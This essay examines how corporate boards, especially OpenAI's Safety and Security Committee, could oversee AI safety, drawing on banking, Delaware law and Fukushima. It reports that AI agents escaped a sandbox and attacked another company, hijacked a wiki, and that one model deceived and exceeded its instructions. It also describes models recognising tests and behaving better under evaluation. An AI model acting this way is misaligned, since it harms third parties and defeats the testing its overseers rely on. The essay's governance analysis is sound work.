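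Suppose a future board has first-hand evidence that a model is dangerous and orders the company to stop training it. The engineers disagree, resign together and train something similar for a competitor. The directors have done everything the duty of oversight requires and are safe from liability, but the public is in about as much danger as before. A board that foresees this might instead bargain with its engineers and allow the training to continue with extra safeguards. If the directors had honestly discussed the choice, a court would probably treat it as a business judgment and not hold them liable for it either.

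## Risk committees and what the AI companies have

Large banks have a risk committee of directors with its own sources of information and direct authority over the bank's risk managers. The committee therefore relies less on what the chief executive tells it than OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

### How a bank's risk committee works

The full board gives the committee a written charter that sets out the risks it supervises and what it may demand from managers. Most or all of its members are outside directors, because an executive whose bonus depends on a business is a poor judge of its dangers. The chief risk officer reports to the committee at each meeting. The other executives then usually leave, and the directors talk privately with the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit.

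The private sessions are useful because they are routine. A risk officer who meets the directors alone every quarter can raise a problem without anyone noticing, whereas asking for a secret meeting would provoke a conflict with the chief executive. At OpenAI, by contrast, Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to the independent directors in a disappearing email.

The committee also agrees limits on risk. Suppose a bank's directors are willing to lose at most $200 million on trading in a very bad week. Risk managers turn that figure into a limit for each trading desk, and the committee decides in advance who must hear about a breach. A small breach might go to the desk's manager and a large one to the chief risk officer the same day, while a breach of the $200 million limit goes straight to the committee's chair. This way, nobody has to judge during a crisis whether the news is bad enough for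 the board.

Risk limits are useless if breaking them has no consequences. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm it lent to, collapsed in March 2021. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated for the bank, found that staff had tolerated repeated breaches of the limits on Archegos.

The Federal Reserve's Regulation YY requires much of this structure at American bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The risk committee must deal only with risk, so Boeing's arrangement, in which the audit committee handled risk in general, would not be allowed at one of these companies. The committee must also meet at least quarterly and keep full records. It needs an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex financial firm. The chief risk officer must report to both the committee and the chief executive.

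Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, provide the main evidence that such arrangements work. They scored American bank holding companies on their risk management from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its best-paid executives or its risk committee met often. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme losses. It is hard to rule out completely that cautious banks may also be the ones that hire powerful risk officers, and the score does not separate the officer's effect from the committee's. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive, which suggests that the reporting line itself matters.

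A risk committee on its own is much weaker protection. Citigroup's committee met twelve times in 2007, the year the bank's mortgage losses began. Silicon Valley Bank also had a risk committee, but the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 and failed the following March.

### Taking risks, monitoring them and auditing both

Banks separate three kinds of work. Traders and lenders take risks and are responsible for them. Risk managers measure those risks and can object, and their pay should not depend on the profits of the people they watch. Internal auditors check both groups, including whether the risk managers' figures are right, and report to directors. Barings collapsed after it let Nick Leeson both make trades and run the office that processed them.

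At an AI company, the people who train and release models take the risks. A separate team should test the models, and its head should not also be responsible for the launch date. An internal auditor would check whether the testers examined the version the company released, whether anyone shortened a test, and whether the results in the directors' papers match the testers' own. The auditor would not need to know whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

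It is unclear how well OpenAI separates this work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had given the work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). If so, they still report to someone whose job is safety, which matters more than whether they form one team. Someone still has to combine their separate assessments for the directors.

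### Twelve companies' promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria, with a quotation and reasons for every score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

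OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, each scored 90% on board oversight. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, scored 10% or less. Naver's 2024 framework gives the final decision on serious AI risks to its board or the board's risk management committee.

These scores rate documents, so a company gets no credit for a good committee that its framework does not mention, and it can score well for a committee that does very little. Alphabet and Meta, for instance, both say in their annual proxy statements that the board's audit committee also oversees major risks. That is some board oversight, but it looks rather like Boeing's, and a court might want to see the committee discussing AI safety in particular.

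Independent checks inside the companies were also rare. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, but the median score was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. A bank's directors can see that a $230 million loss exceeds a $200 million limit, but someone has to judge whether a risk is "severe", and that may be the managers who want to release the model.

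Some of the documents have changed since. Anthropic's safety policy now requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve certain risk reports, so it would probably score higher on board oversight today. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and to summarise its approach for the European Union. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. The new document largely concerns models released to outsiders, while the older one also covers models that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking the new framework, so the stricter promises in the older one may be harder to enforce.

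### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI made its safety committee an independent board body in September 2024, after a 90-day review of the company's safety practices. Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, lists the members at that time as Zico Kolter (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and lawyer Nicole Seligman. Kolter is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, giving the committee a second AI specialist.

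Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. According to *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee reviewed the safety assessment of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. OpenAI also promised in the update to give the committee regular reports on later models, including reports on monitoring after release, and regular contact with the safety and security teams.

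The committee can also overrule the leadership. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) described a power to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware later that year made that power more secure and explicit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes them as allowing the committee to require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee may do so even when a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. That is a stronger power than Regulation YY gives a bank's risk committee, which approves policies and supervises how the bank carries them out but cannot veto a particular loan.

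Kolter does not sit on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, but he attends its meetings and receives "all director information regarding safety and security", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. The Foundation is also entitled to the access it needs to the company's research, models and employees. So in principle, Kolter could question a tester without going through Altman.

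| | Large American bank | OpenAI's committee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written charter | Required | Key documents unpublished |
| Chair | Independent director | Kolter, who is not on the company's board |
| Expertise | At least one experienced risk manager | Two AI researchers |
| Staff | Chief risk officer reports to the committee | Safety teams brief the committee; no public evidence of its own staff |
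| Power to stop work | The rule gives no veto over particular transactions | Can halt a release |

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much power the committee has. The 2025 agreements tie that power to the committee's earlier practice, which an unpublished document from September 2024 apparently describes. Not For Private Gain notes that the contract giving the committee a right to approve the company's actions is also secret. The public wording covers "model development and deployment", so the committee can probably order safeguards for a training run or an internal test as well as for a release, although only the power over releases is explicit.

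### Part-time directors without their own staff

Not For Private Gain argues that part-time directors cannot properly supervise OpenAI's safety decisions without their own staff. The company must give the Foundation staff and resources free of charge, but the agreement covering this is not public. The group found that the Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but, as far as it could tell, nobody to help oversee the company. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

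OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, indicated at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and "ensures safety". This arrangement makes some sense, since a second safety team at the Foundation would know less than the company's own engineers, and Kolter testified that the company had not resisted the committee's requests.

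A bank's directors are also part-time and depend on the bank's employees, but the chief risk officer reports to them too. Under European banking law, a bank cannot remove that officer without the approval of the directors who supervise management. OpenAI could copy this without hiring a second team by making its head of safety report to the committee and letting the committee veto that person's dismissal. The public terms of the committee's authority mention neither the reporting line nor the veto.

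The dismissal of three safety employees in autumn 2026 shows why this protection might be useful. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote the committee a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a week after OpenAI fired them. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The disputes seem to have been about contact with outside organisations and access to an executive's email, and the three maintain that they followed the rules the company had at the time. The letter gives only their side, so it cannot establish whether OpenAI had good grounds. More important for the committee, they also say that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If that is true, Kolter's right to question employees is less useful, because they may not answer frankly.

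Money could also influence the committee. The Foundation will receive additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and could bias decisions about releases. The effect on any one decision is probably small, but a delay of several months has some financial cost for the Foundation, and the committee's members are Foundation directors.

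### Releases that OpenAI delayed or dropped

OpenAI has held models back. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and there have been two more public cases since then, both involving a series of models called Astra.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, it also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that larger training runs for later versions were on hold for longer, and that one restarted on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

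OpenAI then cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It announced on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Giving up a flagship model a few weeks before its launch is expensive, and the decision is good evidence that safety objections can stop a release at OpenAI.

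It is weaker evidence about the committee, because management gave OpenAI's public explanations of these decisions and did not credit the committee with any of them. Managers may have acted because they expected the committee to object, which is how a veto often works, or they may have decided for their own reasons two months after the worst incident in the company's history. The two delays Kolter described are still the only ones anyone has publicly attributed to a formal committee request.

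Astra also showed that OpenAI's limits were incomplete. The Preparedness Framework did not yet specify safeguards for a model at the highest level, so OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached that level. By September 2026 it had classified Astra at that level without making the update, whereas a bank's risk committee would ordinarily want a limit set before traders approached it. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its safeguards. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

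### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show compliance by signing the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the governance commitments.

That chapter borrows heavily from banking. A company meets its commitment on allocating responsibility if it makes these assignments:

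- **Oversight** goes to a committee of the "management body in its supervisory function", which at an American company means the board of directors, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership of the risks** goes to the executives who run activities such as research and product development.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities.
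- **Assurance** goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who checks whether the rest is working and reports to the overseers.

Smaller companies may give oversight to a single director. Signatories must also provide the people responsible with enough staff, money, information and computing power. This commitment is directly relevant to the complaint about OpenAI's committee, but the code sets no minimum number of staff, and OpenAI could argue that its own safety teams are enough.

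The code goes further than Delaware's duty of oversight, but it does not require the board's committee to have a veto. A company could therefore comply fully with a committee that reads reports and asks good questions but has no power to stop anything.

### Receiving reports and stopping work

Suppose two invented companies, Fir and Hazel, each have an alarm like the one at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, which staff traced to a hacking test. Both companies have a risk committee of capable outside directors.

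Fir's committee can only receive reports. If a manager thinks the alarm is important enough, it goes into a paper for the committee's September meeting. By then the agents have attacked another company. The directors do their work properly by asking what happened and recommending changes, but they are too late to prevent the attack.

Hazel's committee has the power to give orders, and months earlier it used that power to require that any test stop if agents reach the internet without permission. The test can restart only when the head of safety, who answers to the committee, agrees in writing. The engineer on call stops the test that afternoon without having to involve any director. The committee then has its own staff find out how the agents got online before anyone switches them back on.

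Hazel's arrangement has drawbacks. Some alarms will be false, and harmless tests will stop while the head of safety investigates. Its directors may also become so involved in daily operations that they end up judging their own decisions. They face more legal risk than Fir's directors because they receive more warnings and leave a record each time they waive the rule. Fir's committee would probably satisfy a Delaware court, so the duty of oversight gives a board little reason to choose Hazel's arrangement.

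When OpenAI is about to release a model, its committee has the same kind of power as Hazel's. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and there is no public evidence that the committee had set any rule for stopping a test.

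## What directors without technical training can check

Most company directors could not run a safety test on an AI model or tell from the results whether someone else had run it well. They have to rely on other people's reports, which Delaware law allows. Directors without technical training can still check quite a lot, but the claims that matter most for catastrophic risk are also the hardest to check.

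### Where the right to rely on others stops

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, its officers, the board's committees, or carefully chosen outside experts. This protection applies to an outside expert's advice only if the director reasonably believes that the subject is within the expert's competence.

Courts presume that directors met these conditions. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Disney shareholders sued over the contract the board gave Michael Ovitz when it hired him as president in 1995. The contract promised him a very large payment if he left through no fault of his own. Ovitz performed poorly and left the next year with the money. Graef Crystal, the pay expert who had advised the board, later admitted that nobody had worked out the total cost of the severance package and said he wished they had. The Delaware Supreme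 Court held that an expert's regrets do not show that the directors were wrong to trust him at the time. It upheld the dismissal of the complaint but let the shareholders revise it.

The court also gave six examples of facts that would defeat the presumption, most of which are easy to imagine at an AI company:

- The directors did not actually rely on the expert, perhaps because they never opened the report.
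- They did not rely in good faith.
- They could not reasonably have thought the expert competent on the subject. A cybersecurity firm is a poor authority on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.
- The company chose the expert carelessly, and the directors were responsible for that.
- The directors ignored something so obvious, and so easy to find out, that doing so was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised.
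- The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

A board that approved a powerful model without asking whether anyone had tested it for weapons knowledge might fit the fifth example. But the standard charter clause would protect the directors from damages.

Directors can ask what a safety test was for without understanding how it worked, and the answer may show that the test has little bearing on their decision. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the Trans Union case, the finance chief, Donald Romans, told the board that $55 a share was within a fair range, and no director asked how he knew. If anyone had, he would presumably have said that his figures were rough and that he had been working out whether a buyer could finance a purchase, not what the company was worth. The Supreme Court of Delaware held that a report must be relevant to the decision and deserves "good faith,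 not blind, reliance". Safety results can mislead a board in the same way, because a test of whether customers will find a model reliable is weak evidence of whether it could escape from a sandbox.

Directors can rely on an expert's report without investigating it themselves, Alexandros Rokas explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018). But they lose this protection if they learn that the advice is wrong, whether from their own expertise or an employee's tip, or if they accept only the advice they like. A director who stands to profit personally from a release should not count on the protection either. The Court of Chancery had limited full protection to directors without a personal interest, and Uebler (2010), in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, argued for extending it to those with one.

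Fewer cases depend on Section 141(e) than one might expect, because directors have many other defences. In an oversight suit, the shareholder has to prove bad faith anyway, and a director who honestly believed a report did not act in bad faith. Directors therefore have only a weak legal reason to check what managers tell them, and the better reason is that managers can be wrong.

### Claims that leave records, and claims that do not

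Claims about what people at the company did are the easiest to check, because most of what they do leaves a record. Four of these claims are particularly useful to a board:

- **The company ran every promised test before release.** A director can compare the tests promised in the published safety framework with the date of each test and the version of the model that the testers used. Developers may keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so a test of last month's version counts for less.
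- **Monitoring covers all internal use.** A director can ask for two lists from different people. Whoever allocates computing power can list every place where the company runs its models, and the security team can list every place it monitors. Anything that appears only on the first list is a gap.
- **Incidents are rare and staff report them quickly.** The log should show when each incident happened, when someone noticed, and when the board heard. A low total may only mean that the company detects few of its incidents, so the delays are often more informative.
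- **Someone answered the safety team's objections.** A register can show each objection, who replied and what changed. If the register is empty, the director should ask the safety team why.

OpenAI's disclosures in autumn 2026 show why delays matter. By early October the company had told more than 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its agents, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). In one case agents had hijacked a German wiki, which OpenAI reportedly knew for months but which became public only when independent researchers revealed it. A director with a properly dated log could have noticed that delay without knowing how an agent works, much as Barings' directors could have questioned Nick Leeson's double role.

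A director cannot verify that a model lacks a dangerous ability. One tester who gets a model to give usable instructions for making a pathogen has shown that it can, but if fifty testers fail, a fifty-first might still succeed with better prompts, better tools or some extra training of the model. Showing that a model will behave in real use as it did in tests is just as hard. Experts cannot be certain of either claim, but they can judge much better than directors whether the testers tried hard enough.

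Directors without technical training can check little beyond whether the company followed its procedures, and a company could follow them perfectly and still release a model that kills people. Checking procedure is still worthwhile, partly because it helps directors judge how far to trust management's other claims. If managers say every test was done before launch, but the records show that two were done a week later, directors have good reason to doubt management's assurance that the model is harmless.

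### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose managers at Larch, an invented AI company, report no serious failures in 3,000 test runs of a new agent. Larch expects customers to run the agent 10 million times in its first year.

If the agent fails in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.001. So if the agent failed more often than 1 time in 1,000, a clean result like Larch's would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 1 in 1,000 the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A director can estimate this bound by dividing three by the number of clean runs.

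At that rate, 10 million real runs would produce about 10,000 serious failures. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot establish that. An agent that fails once in 10,000 runs would pass Larch's test about three times in four, and would fail about 1,000 times in its first year. Larch would need about 30 million clean test runs to bring the upper bound down to one expected failure in 10 million runs.

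Even the figure of 1 in 1,000 depends on two assumptions. One is that the runs are independent. Perhaps Larch's testers wrote only 30 scenarios and ran each 100 times. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, they have only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is nearly 1 in 10.

The other assumption is that the tests represent real use. This is doubtful for misuse, since a criminal will look for requests the testers missed. It is also doubtful when the agent can recognise a test and behaves better during one.

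There is good evidence that models can tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The scores imply that, given one random transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) found that believing they were being evaluated made models less likely to break rules covertly.

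If Larch's agent recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The upper bound on its failure rate in such situations rises to about 1 in 100, which would allow 100,000 failures in 10 million real runs. If the agent recognises every test, the 3,000 clean runs provide almost no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

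However, models sometimes misbehave even when they recognise that they are being tested, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did.

Testers can look in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs that it recognizes it is being tested. This check is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the ability to monitor this reasoning "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction" (quoted by Korbak and colleagues in October 2026). According to Koch's opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), which is critical of OpenAI, the company's own documentation describes GPT-6 Astra as harder to monitor.

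Instead of doing this arithmetic, a lay director at Larch would only need to ask how many different scenarios the testers used, whether the agent seemed to know it was being tested, and how often monitoring has caught similar agents failing in real use. The last figure may be the most valuable because it does not come from a test, but its accuracy depends on the quality of the monitoring.

### Sources other than management

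Outside evaluations are the most obvious alternative to management's account. After the July attack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access, and Nolan reports that critics thought METR had too little time and access. On 12 September Sam Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea". Later that month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", which suggests that nobody can enforce them in court. Anthropic also said in September that it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices.

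An evaluator's usefulness to a board depends partly on who hires it and who decides what it examines. At an American listed company, the board's audit committee hires the financial auditor, and the auditor reports to the committee. A safety committee could do the same with an AI evaluator. If managers hire the evaluator, the directors may get an accurate answer to a question that the managers chose. For example, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood about the week of the attack but not about the warnings in May and June.

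An evaluator's report can reduce or increase directors' exposure to lawsuits. If the report is reassuring and the company chose the evaluator carefully, directors can rely on the evaluator as an expert under section 141(e). An alarming report is a red flag, and shareholders will be able to show exactly when the directors received it. Avoiding an evaluation just to limit the board's own liability would be a poor decision, and consciously avoiding bad news could itself be evidence of bad faith.

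When a claim can be checked against records, internal auditors can do it for much less than an outside investigation would cost. But they work for the company, and few of them could judge whether a test was difficult enough. An outside evaluator with the right specialists could make that judgment.

Directors also need to check the company's monitoring systems, particularly where one AI model monitors another. In *Algorithmic Oversight*, Matera argues that directors of companies that use AI to detect misconduct may rely on the system only if they understand its role and periodically reconsider whether to trust it. When the system misses a problem, it gives the board no red flag. But there may be signs that the system itself is failing, such as an oddly steady number of alerts or whistleblower complaints about things it never detected. Matera calls these second-order red flags. At an AI company,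 if usage doubled in a month and alerts did not rise, directors could reasonably ask why.

Safety staff can tell directors things that no report contains, such as which test they wanted to run but had no time for. They will do this only if they believe it is safe to be frank. In a comment quoted by Nolan, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research organisation LawAI, wrote that the law generally protects Californian whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not when they go to the press or a private safety organisation. Employees therefore have few legally protected ways to raise a serious worry, and telling the board is probably one of them.

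### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed at the start of October 2026, gave their side of each case in their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and in social media posts:

- **Korbak** was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
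- **Balesni** was working on a commitment among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning possible to monitor. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Koch reports that OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations.
- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

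OpenAI gives a very different account of the three researchers' dismissals. It said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026), and it told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI has not published the details, but Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of the company's infrastructure. The three deny leaking information about Astra's design to the press.

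Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Employers often have good reasons to say little about a dismissal, and secrets about a frontier model could be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. People who have lost their jobs also have a reason to describe their conduct favourably. Congressman Greg Casar said that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers, while Bullock declined to judge until he knew what the dismissed employees had shared and with whom.

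The committee's directors are in a much better position to check this, even without technical training. They can read the investigators' file and check whether the policies existed before the conduct that supposedly broke them. This matters because the three say that OpenAI was still writing its rules during the Hugging Face investigation. If Balesni did work with board members, those directors already know what they told him. The letter also mentions a rumour about "a shared board-level memo", which the three say nobody raised with them. The directors should be able to find out whether such a memo exists and who shared it.

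The letter does not identify a false safety report, so the committee can probably still rely on most of what managers tell it about the models. But if managers now say that safety staff feel free to object, the directors have a written warning to the contrary from people who recently worked there. They should at least ask some of the remaining staff in private. They could also compare the number of internal complaints before and after October, though a sudden fall might mean that staff have become afraid to complain.

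The three asked OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company, to stop developing models in ways that make them harder to monitor, and to keep a culture of open discussion with outside safety researchers. As part of the last request, they wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. The committee could ask for those rules without deciding whether the dismissals were fair. Clear rules would also better protect confidential information, since employees would know what they must not share.

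### Directors who are specialists

A board could instead appoint directors who understand the technology, but the evidence from other industries is mixed. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) compared American companies that had to correct their published earnings with similar companies that did not. Corrections were less common where the board or its audit committee had an independent director with financial expertise. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and performed worse during it.

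The two findings are compatible. Accounts are either accurate or not, and an expert is better at spotting errors. But how much risk to take is partly a matter of judgment, and the experts may have been more comfortable with complicated risks than laypeople. Banks that already wanted to take risks may also have recruited directors who would understand them.

An AI specialist would probably be good at spotting a weak test, such as Larch's 30 scenarios run 100 times each. It is much less clear whether the specialist would also be more cautious about releasing a dangerous model. Someone who has spent a career building AI models may have adopted the industry's view of acceptable risk, or may be more alarmed than anyone else on the board. Paul Christiano, for example, put the risk of catastrophe at 15% within three years.

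A specialist can also make the other directors less careful. If one director understands the subject, the rest may stop asking questions and treat that director's silence as approval. Section 141(e) lowers the legal risk of deferring in this way, because it lets directors rely on a board committee. The specialist is less protected. Under the rule Rokas describes, a director whose own expertise reveals that a report is wrong cannot rely on it in good faith, but colleagues who noticed nothing still can.

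Having two specialists helps, mainly because they may disagree. A lay director who cannot evaluate a test can still follow an argument between two people who can, and notice which of them has no answer to an objection. OpenAI's committee has two, Christiano and Zico Kolter. The benefit depends on whether they argue in front of the other members or settle everything beforehand. It would also help if each wrote down a view of a major release before the meeting, so nobody mistakes silence for agreement.

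### Questions for a lay director

A confident executive can answer almost any question about safety from memory, so a director should ask to see the evidence too.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Did we run every test we promised, on the version we are releasing? | The published framework, next to dated test records that identify the model version |
| What result would have made us delay? | A threshold that someone wrote down before the tests began |
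| How many different situations did we test, and did the model seem to recognise them as tests? | A count of distinct scenarios, the testers' notes on the model's reasoning, and results after they removed clues that it was a test |
| Where do we run our models without monitoring them? | An internal audit that compares a list of all computing jobs with a list of the monitored ones |
| How long did each serious incident take to reach us? | A log showing when it happened, when someone noticed and when the board heard |
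| Who objected to this release, and what happened next? | The register of objections, and a private conversation with at least one objector |
| What did the outside evaluators ask for and not get? | A list that the evaluators send directly to the committee |

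## What nuclear, oil and mining disasters show about boards

Courts and investigators have spent years working out what directors knew before disasters in older dangerous industries. The oil company BP, the coal producer Massey Energy and TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, are among the best documented. People inside all three companies had warnings beforehand. So far none of the three has recovered its losses from its directors, though for very different reasons.

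### Fukushima and a disputed forecast

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 15 metres high reached Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's east coast. It flooded most of the emergency generators, the cooling systems failed, and three reactors melted down. In May 2026 more than 22,600 people were still evacuees, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

Government seismologists had published a forecast in July 2002 for earthquakes along the Japan Trench that cause unusually large tsunamis. They counted three in about 400 years, or one every 133 years. If such earthquakes strike at random, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/133), or about 20%. The seismologists thought one could strike anywhere along the trench, and put the 30-year chance for a particular stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, at about 6%.

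The assumption about location was the weak point, because nobody had established that any of the three earthquakes struck off Fukushima. The seismologists later rated their own confidence in the location and the probability as fairly low.

In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used the forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, whose main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that in July Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to examine the estimate instead of ordering protective work, and that his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, agreed in August. The chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and the president, Masataka Shimizu, heard at a meeting in February 2009 that a tsunami of about 14 metres could hit the plant, and let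 the decision stand.

After the accident, shareholders brought a derivative suit against these four men and a fifth executive. All five were also directors, and the shareholders sued no outside directors, according to Hamabe's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*. Japanese law, like British law, can make directors pay damages for carelessness, so the shareholders did not have to prove bad faith.

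In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered the four executives to pay TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). The court considered the forecast scientifically reliable because leading researchers had compiled it. It held that a nuclear operator must prevent an accident even if the probability is remote, because the damage could lead to "the collapse of our nation". TEPCO could have made its main buildings and equipment watertight in about two years, and had already done so in parts of the plant. The court therefore blamed the executives for delaying precautions while the engineers studied the estimate.

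The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment on 6 June 2025. It held that the forecasts were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). Hamabe adds that the court found the executives' inaction understandable because seismologists were uncertain and the government's own disaster planners had not adopted the forecast. The court also considered how halting the plant would have affected electricity supplies and prices, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, a bulletin from an anti-nuclear group.

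The two courts disagreed about the science, but they also seem to have had different precautions in mind. A 6% chance of an earthquake in 30 years is roughly 1 in 500 a year. If every such earthquake caused an accident that cost TEPCO 13.32 trillion yen, the company's expected loss was about 25 billion yen a year. Someone who thought the seismologists had overstated the probability tenfold would still have expected a loss of 2.5 billion yen a year. Even that weaker forecast would justify spending a good deal on watertight doors, but perhaps not shutting a plant with six reactors.

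Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are still weaker evidence, even when they give higher probabilities. Paul Christiano, the OpenAI director who put the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year, was giving a personal judgement, whereas the earthquake forecast extrapolated from four centuries of earthquakes. A judge who agreed with the Tokyo High Court would be unlikely to expect a board to stop training a model because of Christiano's estimate. The District Court's reasoning would at least require inexpensive precautions, such as stopping a test whenever its agents reach the internet without permission.

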